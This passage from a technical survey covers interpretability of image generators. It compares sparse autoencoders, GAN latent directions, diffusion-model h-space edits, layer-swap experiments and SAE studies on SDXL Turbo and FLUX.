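There are alternatives to PCA besides sparsity. Barez and colleagues describe two studies from 2026 in which older techniques matched or nearly matched SAEs on language models. One used independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent signals, and the other used a form of matrix factorisation in which features can only add to one another.

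### Sparse coding in earlier vision research

Sparse coding began in vision research. In the 1990s, Olshausen and Field trained a dictionary to rebuild patches of natural photographs from a few entries, and found that the entries resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex. Xing, Zhu and Wu (2019) applied the idea to an image generator in *Inducing Sparse Coding and And-Or Grammar from Generator Network*. Their TopK rule keeps the K largest activations in each layer's feature maps, across all positions and channels, and sets the others to zero.

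Xing and colleagues trained a generator with one fully connected layer and two convolutional layers on 5,000 celebrity faces. The filters in the last layer came to resemble eyes, noses, mouths and chins, and those in the layer before it combined such parts into larger areas of a face. They report that these patterns did not appear without the TopK rule, but they judged the filters by eye. They trained the network by maximum likelihood instead of against a discriminator, so it was not a GAN. The sparsity was also part of the generator from the start, so this method, unlike an SAE, cannot analyse a generator that has already been trained.

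Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied SAEs to an image classifier whose early units earlier researchers had catalogued in detail. The catalogue included a family of units that respond to curves at different angles, but no unit responded to curves at certain angles. Gorton trained SAEs on five early layers, with two to eight times as many features as units, and found features that respond to curves at several of the missing angles.

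One unit had puzzled earlier researchers because it responded to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE mainly split it into two single-curve features and a third feature that still responded to both curves. Gorton suspected the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. In these, the double-curve feature was weaker and the single-curve features were stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also shows that the features an SAE finds depend on its settings.

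Gorton looked at pictures from ten levels of each feature's activation instead of only the strongest. This guards against the kind of misleading label that Bau and colleagues found when people saw only the pictures with a unit's highest activations. Still, the results are a set of examples, and Gorton says they seem representative but does not try to show this systematically.

Stevens and colleagues compared two larger networks. CLIP learned by matching pictures with captions, while DINOv2 learned from pictures alone. In an SAE with 24,576 features, they found a CLIP feature that responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The nearest DINOv2 feature also responded to Brazilian pictures, but it responded most strongly to pictures of lamps. They concluded that learning from captions gives CLIP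 cultural knowledge that DINOv2 lacks. This is plausible, but the absence of a feature from one SAE is weak evidence that the network does not represent the concept.

In intervention experiments, suppressing a feature for sand or grass removed only that label from a segmentation of the scene, and changing features for a bird's markings changed the predicted species. The networks in these experiments analyse existing pictures, so the experiments test how a network recognises sand, not how a generator draws it.

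SAEs trained on CLIP can steer an image generator. Some diffusion models accept a CLIP embedding, one vector that summarises a whole picture, in place of a text prompt. A user can change a sparse feature of the embedding and generate a new picture from it. The edit changes only the generator's input, so it reveals how CLIP organises pictures but little about the generator's layers. It also can't target one part of the picture, because the embedding has no spatial positions. *LouvreSAE* (2025) trained an SAE on the latent embeddings of image generators, using works of art, and found features for brushwork, texture and colour palette. Researchers have also trained SAEs inside diffusion models. *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, the project page for the work by Surkov and colleagues, describes that work as the first to do so for text-to-image models.

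### Rare attributes in a GAN's latent code

A GAN's latent code has practical advantages over a set of sparse features. Editing it takes one addition and one forward pass. The code also determines the picture completely, apart from any extra noise inside the generator, whereas an SAE always leaves some reconstruction error. It can often be recovered from a generated picture, so one can return to that picture and explore others near it.

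Latent directions are poorly suited to rare attributes that are either present or absent. Suppose 1% of faces wear an eyepatch. If a single direction n controls this, the eyepatch should appear when nᵀz exceeds about 2.33, since a standard normal variable exceeds that value 1% of the time. A whole direction of z then varies across all pictures but makes a difference in only one in a hundred. The generator is also continuous, so some codes near the boundary must produce something between an eyepatch and none. With only 512 dimensions, z has too few independent directions for each of thousands of rare attributes to have its own. The generator has to encode many of them as combinations of entries, which makes them harder to find and control.

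A sparse feature suits this case much better. It can be zero in 99% of pictures and positive in the rest, and adding another feature to the dictionary doesn't require another dimension in the network. This makes an SAE on a GAN's activations an obvious experiment, but it is unclear whether anyone has tried it. Several papers come close:

- *Self Sparse Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) trained a GAN to produce sparse feature maps, so the sparsity was part of the generator, as it was for Xing and colleagues.
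- *CLIP2StyleGAN* (2021) used PCA and independent component analysis to find directions in CLIP embeddings, then translated them into StyleGAN edits.
- *Expanding the Latent Space of StyleGAN for Real Face Editing* (2022) added a sparsity penalty to StyleGAN's editing directions, but learned those directions from an attribute classifier.
- *The Deepfake Detective* (2025) trained an SAE on a network that detects fake pictures, not on one that makes them.
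- *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) predicted named concepts from StyleGAN's latent codes.

None of these trains an SAE on a GAN's internal activations. Others may have tried, and an unsuccessful attempt might never have been published. StyleGAN would make a good test because Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman found single-channel controls for only 16 of 26 face attributes. One could check whether an SAE finds a single feature for any of the other ten, such as "young".

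### Different runs find different features

Sparse features may reflect the SAE more than the network it analyses. SAE training starts from random weights, and Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs with the same design and data but different starting weights often share fewer than half of their features. Common, clear features tend to reappear, while rare or context-specific ones vary a lot. This variation weakens the case for SAEs on rare attributes, where it had looked strongest because latent codes and principal components handle them badly.

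The toy layer shows one source of the problem. The activation (1.2, 1.6) can be explained exactly as either a window alone or a tree with a door. Sparsity favours the window, but the network does not necessarily use the sparsest explanation. In classical theory, a dictionary can be recovered if its directions are close enough to perpendicular. Barez and colleagues doubt that the features of large language models meet this condition, because many of them are correlated.

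Unstable features can still be useful. If changing a feature reliably adds or removes trees without changing the rest of the picture, that result holds even if another SAE would divide the activations differently. Claims about the whole dictionary, such as how many features a layer has or which concepts it lacks, are much less secure. Training several SAEs and keeping only the features that recur would help, but it multiplies the compute needed.

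Some features will also match a class by chance, because comparing 24,576 features with the 390 object, part and material classes that Bau and colleagues used means checking more than nine million pairs. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) guarded against chance matches by pairing each feature with an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the label. A feature passes only if it predicts the label clearly better than its copy.

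The test used a small language model and film reviews labelled as positive or negative. Of the 512 most active features, 129 passed at a threshold meant to keep false discoveries to about 10%. Enkhbayar describes the remaining 75% as noise or spurious correlations, which goes too far, because a feature can represent something real, such as place names, without predicting whether a review is positive. The method would be more useful for checking a specific claim, for example that a certain feature tracks windows.

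### Steering compared with simpler methods

The most direct practical objection comes from language models, where researchers have compared SAEs with other steering methods. In AxBench, a benchmark introduced by Wu and colleagues in 2025, a model must follow an instruction while working in a given concept, such as baseball. Another language model rates the answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. Wu and colleagues found that simple baselines beat SAEs and that prompting worked much better than other methods.

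Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute part of this verdict. They argue that many of the labels language models had generated for SAE features were poor. They looked for features whose activity matched the topic tags users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the best matches, filtered them by a measure of each feature's effect on the output, and chose a separate steering strength for each one.

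Steering with these features came close to LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, and was about equal to it on several sites. Prompting still did better overall. Part of the improvement in steering probably came from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones. However, the gap between steering and prompting nearly closed on the rating for including the concept, which supports the claim that the new labels described what the features did. Removing the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference.

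The two results are compatible. Jørgensen and Hansen compared selected features with a baseline of 100 random features and their existing labels. They show that an SAE has some features that steer well, but not that it has one for every concept a user might want. Their selection also needed labelled data, so the method loses part of the advantage of training without labels. Barez and colleagues conclude that when labels are available, supervised methods often detect and steer concepts better than SAEs, and they recommend SAEs mainly for finding concepts nobody has specified in advance.

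## Where a diffusion model represents its image

In a GAN, one short vector determines almost the whole picture, so it is the natural place to make edits. A diffusion model has no obvious equivalent. The candidates are its starting noise, the prompt embedding, the compressed picture and the activations inside the denoising network.

Schaerf compares the candidates on four properties that people often assume a latent space has:

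- Density: any point drawn from the space's distribution gives a picture like those in the training data.
- Smoothness: nearby points give similar pictures.
- Organisation: distances between points match the similarities people see, and a point between two pictures gives a mixture of them.
- Relevance: changing the point noticeably changes the picture.

### The inputs and the compressed picture

These are Schaerf's verdicts for models that take a prompt. They rest on example pictures rather than measured scores.

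| Candidate | Dense | Smooth | Organised | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | Yes | Partly | No | Only to the composition |
| Prompt embedding | Mostly | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Compressed picture | No | No | No | "Arbitrary" |

The starting noise represents the image better in a model without a prompt. Under DDIM sampling, it then determines the entire picture, and Haas and colleagues note that moving between two noise samples changes the picture smoothly. However, the noise has far more dimensions than a GAN's input. A 256 × 256 colour picture starts from 196,608 random numbers, compared with 512 in StyleGAN. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) also contrasts GANs with the high-dimensional noise of diffusion models. Useful directions are also harder to find in the noise than in the middle layer of the network. Haas and colleagues needed more than 200 labelled examples to find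 a good smile direction in the noise, but only a few in the middle layer.

The prompt embedding strongly affects the image, but its geometry does not match what people see. When Schaerf generated an image from the point halfway between the embeddings for a dog and for an astronomer riding a horse, it showed the interior of a room. The end-of-sentence vector, which CLIP uses to summarise the whole prompt, is the best-behaved part of the embedding, but Schaerf found that it had no relevance to the final image.

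Schaerf compares decoding the compressed picture to decompressing a JPEG. The decoder works only from this compressed grid, and any large change to the grid changes the picture, so it is odd to call the grid's relevance arbitrary. A better objection is that editing the grid is not much easier than editing pixels.

### h-space and its edit rule

That leaves the activations inside the denoising network. In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) proposed the U-Net's middle layer as that latent space and named it h-space. The models they studied generate pixels directly, take no prompt, and were trained on faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms or painted portraits.

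Their edit rule starts from the two parts of a DDIM step:

xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · Pₜ + Dₜ

Pₜ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

Dₜ = √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · ε̂

Pₜ is the current estimate of the finished picture, and Dₜ adds back the predicted noise that should remain after this step. Shifting ε̂ to edit the picture has little effect on the step's output, because the shift enters the two terms with opposite signs and nearly cancels. For example, if ᾱₜ = 0.5 and the single-step factor αₜ = 0.99, adding 1 to an entry of ε̂ changes the Pₜ term by −0.711 and the Dₜ term by +0.704, for a net change of −0.007.

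Kwon and colleagues therefore edited only Pₜ. They also made the change in the middle layer, by adding an offset Δhₜ to its activations, instead of shifting ε̂ directly:

xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · Pₜ(ε̂ with Δhₜ) + Dₜ(ε̂ without Δhₜ)

This rule, called Asyrp (asymmetric reverse process), requires two passes through the network at each edited step. Haas and colleagues later found that edits also work when the offset affects both parts, which takes only one pass. Asyrp mainly strengthens the edit, and changing the size of the offset has a very similar effect. The offset's effects on the two parts nearly cancel within one step, but this evidently doesn't prevent an edit, probably because small changes add up over many steps.

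Kwon and colleagues used CLIP, which places pictures and texts in the same space, to find the offset for a smile. They trained a small extra network to output Δhₜ from hₜ and t, and kept the diffusion model's own weights fixed. The loss favours changing Pₜ in the direction that leads from the text "face" to the text "smiling face", and penalises the total change to Pₜ. Training took about 20 minutes with 1,000 pictures and three graphics cards.

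To add a smile, the sampler applies the offset from t = 1,000 down to t = 513. It then denoises normally, and from t = 167 it adds fresh noise to improve fine detail. Larger changes, such as turning a photograph into a Pixar-style character, need a longer editing period. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) still describes the process in these three stages.

The offsets behave much like latent directions in a GAN. Kwon and colleagues optimised an offset to make one face smile, and it made other faces smile too, while a shift optimised for ε̂ distorted them. Scaling the offset changed the strength of the smile, and reversing its sign removed it, although training had never included negative values. Adding the offsets for two attributes changed both. Averaging an offset over 20 pictures or over the edited steps made little difference, at least for attributes that the training photographs included.

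Most of this evidence is example edits. Kwon and colleagues also asked 80 people to compare their edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each attribute. People preferred the h-space edits in 95% of comparisons for ordinary facial expressions and 63% for styles absent from the training photographs. This comparison supports the method as an editing tool, but it doesn't test whether the offsets are linear.

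Kwon and colleagues chose the middle layer because it has the smallest grid and no skip connection feeds directly into it. They then tried the same training on other layers, with the middle layer numbered 8. Offsets in layers 1 to 6 hardly changed the picture, and those after layer 9 caused severe artifacts. Layers 7 and 9 also produced the desired edits but were harder to tune, so the middle layer is the most convenient place to edit these models.

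### GAN methods in h-space

Haas and colleagues applied three GAN methods to h-space. In their face model, the middle layer has 512 feature maps of 8 × 8 positions, or 32,768 numbers at each denoising step.

They began with principal components, as in GANSpace. They generated many faces, saved the middle-layer activations at every step, and ran PCA separately for each step. They then joined the j-th components from all the steps into one editing direction. Several of these directions controlled pose, gender, age or a smile. Random directions of the same length made only small changes, and lengthening them spoiled the picture before it produced a meaningful edit. It is a little surprising that joining the components works, because PCA doesn't guarantee that the j-th component at one step matches the j-th at the next, or even has the same sign.

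Apart from the smile, the principal components produced global changes. To find more local ones, Haas and colleagues looked for the directions in which a small change to the middle layer's activations, hₜ, most alters the predicted noise. A small change Δh alters the noise by about JₜΔh, where Jₜ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every entry of hₜ. The directions are therefore the leading right singular vectors of Jₜ, or equivalently the leading eigenvectors of JₜᵀJₜ. SeFa used the same calculation on a GAN, with a fixed weight matrix in place of Jₜ. The Jacobian depends on the picture and the step, so these directions are specific to one picture.

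For this model, Jₜ has 196,608 rows and 32,768 columns, or more than six billion entries. Haas and colleagues avoided computing it in full by using power iteration. This method starts with a random vector, then repeatedly multiplies it by JₜᵀJₜ and rescales it. Each multiplication enlarges the vector's component along the leading direction more than any other, so the vector converges to that direction. Automatic differentiation computes each product without storing Jₜ.

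This method found directions that opened and closed the eyes or mouth and raised the eyebrows. A direction calculated at one step worked when applied at every step, and directions from one face had similar effects on others. A user can also restrict the calculation to one region of the picture to find the directions that change that region most.

The supervised method resembles InterFaceGAN but needs no hyperplane. A classifier scores generated faces on an attribute, and the direction is the average hₜ of the highest-scoring faces minus the average of the lowest-scoring ones, at every step. Haas and colleagues then removed unwanted effects by projection, as Shen and colleagues had done in GANs. They edited 100 faces in each direction, repeated this ten times and used CLIP to measure the changes. Some of their results are:

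| Edit | Smile | Glasses | Age | Gender | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, original | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Glasses, projected | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Age, original | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Age, projected | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Gender, original | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Gender, projected | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.07 |

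The original glasses direction changed the age and gender scores about twice as much as the glasses score. Projection removed most of this entanglement, but the glasses edit then changed the hat score almost as much as the glasses score, and the age edit still changed the glasses score nearly as much as before. Some of the remaining overlap may come from CLIP, which was used to compute all the scores.

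Both unsupervised methods gave less interpretable directions for churches and bedrooms than for faces. Haas and colleagues attribute this to the face photographs being aligned. StyleGAN also had far fewer local channels for bedrooms than for faces, so the difficulty is not limited to diffusion models.

### Measuring distance through the middle layer

Park, Kwon and colleagues used h-space to find directions in the noisy picture xₜ. They described the method in *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) and developed it in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023). Ordinary distance between two noisy pictures says little about how different they will look after denoising, so they measured a change to xₜ by how far it moves the middle layer:

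length² = ‖J·dx‖² = dxᵀJᵀJ dx

Here dx is a small change to the noisy picture xₜ, and J is the Jacobian of hₜ with respect to xₜ. Geometers call this a pullback metric. If two pixel changes of the same size move hₜ by 3 and by 0.1, the first is 30 times longer under this metric. The leading right singular vectors of J are the directions in xₜ that move the middle layer most, and Park and colleagues edited pictures by moving xₜ along them. In a model that takes a prompt, these directions can also depend on it.

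The edit has an advantage over adding an offset to hₜ. Because it changes xₜ itself, the skip connections carry the edited picture too.

One could instead measure how each change affects the finished picture. However, *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that this requires differentiating through every remaining denoising step, perhaps 100, which takes a great deal of computation for a large model. Using the middle layer takes less computation, and it is a reasonable substitute if straight-line distances in h-space correspond to visible differences. Park and colleagues need this to hold only for small changes. It is less clear whether it holds more widely, and *RemEdit* (2026) argues that linearity is not the best explanation for the stability of h-space edits.

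### What the middle layer leaves out

A simple test of a latent code is to swap it between two pictures. Haas and colleagues generated two faces, then exchanged their middle-layer activations at every denoising step while keeping each picture's noise the same. The swap exchanged high-level features such as gender, but each picture kept its own background. In StyleGAN, by contrast, swapping the latent code w between two faces would exchange everything except the fine details that come from added noise.

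The background survives because the skip connections carry information around the middle layer. This also fits a limitation Kwon and colleagues report, that their edits changed the main object but seldom altered the overall style or the objects around it. Changing the middle layer alone also disturbs its relation to the skip connections, a problem Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024) had to deal with when they combined the features of two pictures in *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*.

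A point in h-space can't be turned directly into a picture, as a GAN's z can, because the network computes hₜ afresh from xₜ at each step and needs the skip connections to use it. *Diffusion Mental Averages* (2026) faced this problem in making an average picture of a concept. With a GAN, one could average latent codes and run the generator, but the diffusion method had to adjust several noise samples until their denoising paths converged.

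H-space does fairly well on Schaerf's four properties for face models. Kwon and colleagues added random offsets as large as a smile edit, and the faces remained realistic and changed only slightly. This is some evidence that the space is dense and smooth. The linear edits suggest that it is organised. The layer is clearly relevant, but it does not determine the whole image.

Kwon and colleagues warned that h-space might mean something different in Stable Diffusion because of the model's structure. *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections* (Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025) found that swapping the middle layer in Stable Diffusion had an almost imperceptible effect. Two of the skip connections mattered much more because they carried the spatial structure. Injecting them could turn a painted bird into a sparrow or an eagle while keeping the rest of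 the scene.

The middle layer of a latent diffusion model, called h-space, can still hold readable information. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that paintings by different artists form separate clusters in h-space at all four noise levels it examined. It also used h-space to guide style, so the weak effect of swapping may not hold for every model or kind of edit.

### Structure, content and surface in different layers

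Schaerf extended the swap to every layer. The experiment generates an original picture and an edited one in parallel, and copies one layer's activations from the edit into the original at every denoising step. Repeating this for each layer shows which parts of the picture each layer can change.

Almost every model had one or more layers that mainly set the structure of the picture, others that set its content, and others that set colours and surface details. The positions of these layers varied:

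- In Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, the most important layers are late in the first half of the U-Net.
- In Stable Diffusion XL, they are the middle layer and the early layers of the second half.
- In Kandinsky, another text-to-image model, they are all in the second half.

The order of the layers also varies between models. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the layers for surface details come before those for content, while in most models they come after. A researcher therefore can't choose a layer for an SAE in one model based on which layer worked in another.

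Schaerf judged these results by eye, so the boundaries between structure, content and surface are approximate. Schaerf also uses the results to dispute the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that large models converge on similar internal representations because they all learn the structure of reality. The injections are weak evidence against it, because two models could represent content in much the same way but at different depths. Testing the hypothesis would require comparing the representations themselves.

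Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux are built from transformer blocks, and Schaerf found the same division of labour there. These models have no narrow middle layer and so no equivalent of h-space, but image attributes can still be edited. *FluxSpace* (2025) describes another internal space for editing images in rectified-flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models and learn nearly straight paths from noise to picture. A user can turn a car into a truck by giving the keyword "truck", without training the model further or marking the area to change.

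### "Concept neurons" that are weights

In *Cones*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) claimed to have found small groups of "concept neurons" in Stable Diffusion 1.4, with each group responsible for a particular subject. Although they are called neurons, each one is a single weight in the layers that compute the keys and values for attention. Unlike the tree units that Bau and colleagues found in GANs, it stays the same for every picture and has no feature map.

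Liu and colleagues wanted to teach the model a specific subject, such as one particular cat, from a few photographs. They used a loss L that is low when the model reproduces this cat in response to a new text label and still draws other cats normally. A weight θ qualifies as a concept neuron if

θ · ∂L/∂θ > 0

This condition means that moving θ slightly towards zero lowers the loss. If θ = 0.5 and the gradient is 2, reducing θ to 0.4 lowers the loss by about 0.2. If θ = −0.5 with the same gradient, moving it towards zero raises the loss, so the weight doesn't qualify. In practice, the method adds up this product at several points as the weights shrink and keeps the weights whose sum exceeds a threshold.

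Liu and colleagues then set all the selected weights to zero, and the cat appeared. By contrast, ablating tree units in a GAN made the trees disappear. Removing the selected weights brings the diffusion model closer to drawing the cat, so they are not where it stores the cat.

Switching off about 1.3% of the weights in the attention layers was enough to produce one subject. Switching off the groups for a cat and a wooden pot together produced both in one picture. In the layer the researchers examined, the two groups shared only 2.4% of their concept neurons. With two to four subjects, the method scored higher than three rival methods on matching both the prompt and the reference photographs. With a single subject, it matched the prompt best, but two of the rivals reproduced the subject more closely.

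These results show how small a change can teach a model a new subject, and the method is closer to rewriting a GAN's weights than to dissecting its units. It chooses the weights to fit photographs that the user supplies, so the results don't show that the model already had a component for the cat. A closer equivalent of GAN dissection would look for activations that are high wherever the model draws a cat, then set them to zero and see whether the cat disappears.

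## Sparse autoencoders tested on diffusion models

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo. One of them, David Bau, had led the work on GAN dissection. As in that work, they looked for components that match something in the picture and then changed them during generation, but the components were sparse features instead of units.

### Sparse features in SDXL Turbo

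SDXL Turbo's U-Net has 11 transformer blocks that take in the prompt through cross-attention. Surkov and colleagues ablated each block in turn and compared the resulting pictures by eye. They then trained a separate SAE on each of the four blocks that seemed to matter most: down.2.1 in the first half of the network, mid.0 in the middle, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 in the second half.

A transformer block adds its output to the activations it receives. At position (i, j) of the grid, the SAE sees only the added part:

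ΔD_ij = D_ij(out) − D_ij(in)

This ties each sparse feature to what one block computes. An SAE trained on the total could pick up something that an earlier block had already added.

The training data came from SDXL Turbo as it generated images in one step from 1.5 million captions. For each image, each block produces a 16 × 16 grid of vectors with 1,280 entries, which gives 384 million vectors per SAE. The main dictionaries have 5,120 features, four times the number of vector entries, and use the TopK rule. An additional loss made inactive features contribute to the reconstruction, and no dead features remained after training.

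To edit a picture, a user chooses a feature with decoder direction f and paints the area where it should apply:

ΔD′_ij = ΔD_ij + A_ij · f

A_ij is the chosen strength inside the painted area and zero elsewhere. For example, a user can add a "tiger texture" feature to a pirate's face without editing the rest of the picture. Surkov and colleagues describe this kind of intervention as similar to those in GAN Dissection, such as inserting door units at one position. They point out that GAN Dissection needed segmentation maps to find the units for a concept, whereas an SAE finds its features without them.

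To name the features in down.2.1, the team showed GPT-4o pictures in which a feature was inactive, weakly active or strongly active, and asked for a short caption. The captions included "Luxury kitchen interiors and designs" and "Yarn and Knitting Textiles". Captions for the other three blocks were unsatisfactory because their features have subtler effects.

### Do the features match what they draw?

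Surkov and colleagues checked how specific each feature is by taking ten pictures that activate it strongly and measuring their similarity to one another with CLIP. They did the same for neurons in the blocks' feed-forward layers.

| Block | Sparse features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| mid.0 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| up.0.0 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| up.0.1 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Random pictures scored 0.57, and pictures from the same prompt scored 0.89. The team tested principal components only in down.2.1, where their best score was 0.66, about the same as for neurons. The measure compares whole pictures, so scores are probably too low for features that represent small things. A feature could respond consistently to buttons even if the pictures containing them otherwise look nothing alike.

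The team used the captions for down.2.1 in a causal test. They gave the model an empty prompt and switched on one feature in the block, with all the others off. The resulting pictures had an average CLIP similarity of 0.19 with the feature's caption, compared with 0.21 for pictures that naturally activated the feature and 0.12 for random pictures. GPT-4o wrote the captions without access to the empty-prompt pictures, so the result is good evidence that many features in this block help produce what their captions describe.

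Features did not always activate where their captions suggested they should. When the team generated pictures from the 100 prompts closest to each feature's caption, the feature was active somewhere in 60% of the pictures on average, compared with 6% for a random baseline. Some captions may be imprecise, and SDXL Turbo sometimes fails to draw what the prompt describes.

Other examples are harder to interpret. For a prompt about a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party, Surkov and colleagues "turned off" one feature and the strings of lights disappeared. Turning off another removed the umbrellas. In both cases, they added −6 times the feature's own activation. Ablation would have added −1 times the activation, setting it to zero, whereas −6 leaves the feature at five times its normal strength in the opposite direction. The result shows that the direction controls the lights, but the intervention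 is much stronger than ablation.

### Moving features between pictures

Surkov and colleagues created the RIEBench benchmark to compare sparse features with other ways of editing images. Each example has two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with "pig" in place of "bunny". The model generates both pictures from the same noise, and a segmentation network marks the bunny in one and the pig in the other.

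The method then averages each feature's activation over the marked areas and scores the feature by

γ = s_pig / Σ s_pig − s_bunny / Σ s_bunny

where s is the feature's average activation and the sums run over all features. A feature that accounts for 10% of the activation in the pig and 2% in the bunny has a score of 0.08. The method generates the bunny again, this time adding the features with the highest scores and subtracting those with the lowest. The result should look more like a pig, with as little change as possible to everything else.

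The prompts came from PIEBench, an image-editing benchmark. The team took the first 50 examples for each of nine kinds of edit and discarded those where the pictures or masks were wrong, which left 296. They scored each edited picture by its CLIP similarity to the new prompt and by LPIPS, a measure of how different the picture looks from the original. The best method gains the most similarity to the prompt for a given amount of change from the original.

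One alternative to sparse features was to move neurons, of which each block has 51,200. The other, activation steering, added the pig's update and subtracted the bunny's without splitting either into features.

Sparse features did best for every kind of edit except deleting objects, where the object often reappeared elsewhere in the picture. But Surkov and colleagues still call the simple steering baseline "highly effective". As they moved more sparse features at normal strength, the result approached that of steering, apart from the SAE's reconstruction error, as expected, since the features add up to most of the same update. An SAE has the advantage of letting a user move only part of the difference between the pig and the bunny, while steering moves all of it at a chosen strength. The size of this advantage is uncertain, since each kind of edit has only 20 to 47 examples.

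RIEBench again requires a segmentation network, which SAE training had made unnecessary, because the network's masks determine which features to move. It also requires a picture of the pig before the edit begins.

### What the blocks do

Surkov and colleagues suggest that down.2.1 determines the composition, up.0.0 adds local details, and up.0.1 adds colour, texture and style. Users of the model already knew down.2.1 as the "composition" block and up.0.1 as the "style" block, so the SAEs mainly add detail about what each block contains. The role of mid.0 is less clear. Many of its features mark positions, such as the lower right of a face or the left edge of the main object, and changing them has little visible effect.

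Some measurements support these roles. Changing up.0.1 features in proportion to their activation, at a strength of −5, altered the area where they were active by an average of 73.1 on a colour scale that runs to 765, and the rest of the picture by 16.4. For down.2.1, the averages were 124.2 and 94.4, as expected if it controls the whole composition. (The table's caption lists the two areas in the opposite order, but according to the accompanying text, the effect was stronger inside the active area.) The areas that activated up.0.1 features were also the most uniform in colour.

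The results on RIEBench differ slightly. The selected features came most often from up.0.1 for edits to colour, material, background and style, and from up.0.0 for other edits. Few came from down.2.1, which surprised Surkov and colleagues because that block's features had strong effects elsewhere. One likely reason is that the two images in each example share their noise and most of their prompt, so their compositions are similar and composition features should mostly cancel out in γ. If so, how often a block's features are selected depends on the choice of edits as well as the block's importance.

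The weak effect of mid.0 fits the finding that swapping the middle layer in Stable Diffusion hardly changes the picture. It fits less well with Schaerf's experiments on Stable Diffusion XL, where the middle layer was among the most important. But Schaerf copied a layer's complete activations, whereas mid.0 is only the update from one transformer block, and SDXL Turbo has been trained further than Stable Diffusion XL.

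In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) studied how finely different layers distinguish between pictures. They fed lightly noised photographs into Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt, pooled each layer's activations over all positions, and trained TopK SAEs on the results. Each feature therefore describes a whole picture and has no feature map.

On photographs of pets, features in the middle layer grouped animals in similar positions, whatever their breed. In the second half of the U-Net, features in layer up_ft1 grouped animals by breed, and those in the next layer, up_ft2, grouped textures such as grass. Kim and colleagues conclude that the representation goes from coarse to fine and back to coarse. They measured this by calculating the standard deviation of the class labels of the ten pictures that most activated each feature, so a lower score means the feature is more specific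 to one class.

| Layer | Pets | Caltech-101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 9.48 | 9.35 | 25.35 |
| up_ft0 | 9.90 | 15.65 | 29.10 |
| up_ft1 | 8.59 | 21.33 | 34.3 |
| up_ft2 | 9.67 | 25.61 | 36.38 |

The middle layer had the purest features for Caltech-101 and ImageNet, which contain many kinds of object. Kim and colleagues suggest that rough shapes are enough to tell an elephant from a sailing ship, but not one dog breed from another. The best layer for an SAE therefore depends on what a researcher wants to find.

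The purity score is a crude measure because class numbers are arbitrary. A feature that mixes breeds 1 and 2 scores much better than one that mixes breeds 1 and 37. If the 37 breeds are numbered in order, ten random pictures would score about 10, so 8.59 is not much of an improvement. Kim and colleagues got stronger evidence by training small classifiers on the same layers. The classifiers identified the breed with 88.6% accuracy from up_ft1 and 70.0% from the middle layer. However, probing of this kind doesn't test whether the layer uses this information to draw a picture.

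In a diffusion transformer with about as many parameters as the U-Net, the purest features for pets came from block 14, near the middle of the network. The U-Net's middle layer had features that grouped animals by position, but Kim and colleagues found none in block 14 or other blocks of the transformer.

### Good reconstruction with few usable features

In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual stream of FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters. Their first SAEs could explain more than 60% of the variance, but over 99% of the features were dead after training.

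This appears to happen because a few dozen principal components contain most of the variance in FLUX.1's activations. Suppose one component has a standard deviation of 100 and another a standard deviation of 1. A 10% error in the large component typically adds about 100 to the squared error, while ignoring the small one adds only about 1. Training therefore mostly reduces error in the large components, even if the small ones contain most of the interesting distinctions.

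Shabalin and colleagues solved this by rescaling every principal component to the same variance before training, which cut the share of dead features to below 30%. Standardising the original entries worked about as well. Surkov and colleagues may have avoided the problem in SDXL Turbo by training on updates, which leave out what earlier blocks have accumulated, but nobody has compared the two choices on the same model.

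In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the problem more systematically by training 150 SAEs on two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. The SAEs covered five layers, five ways of preparing the activations or setting the initial bias, and three designs. The designs were the L1 penalty, TopK, and JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature. Every dictionary had 18,432 features.

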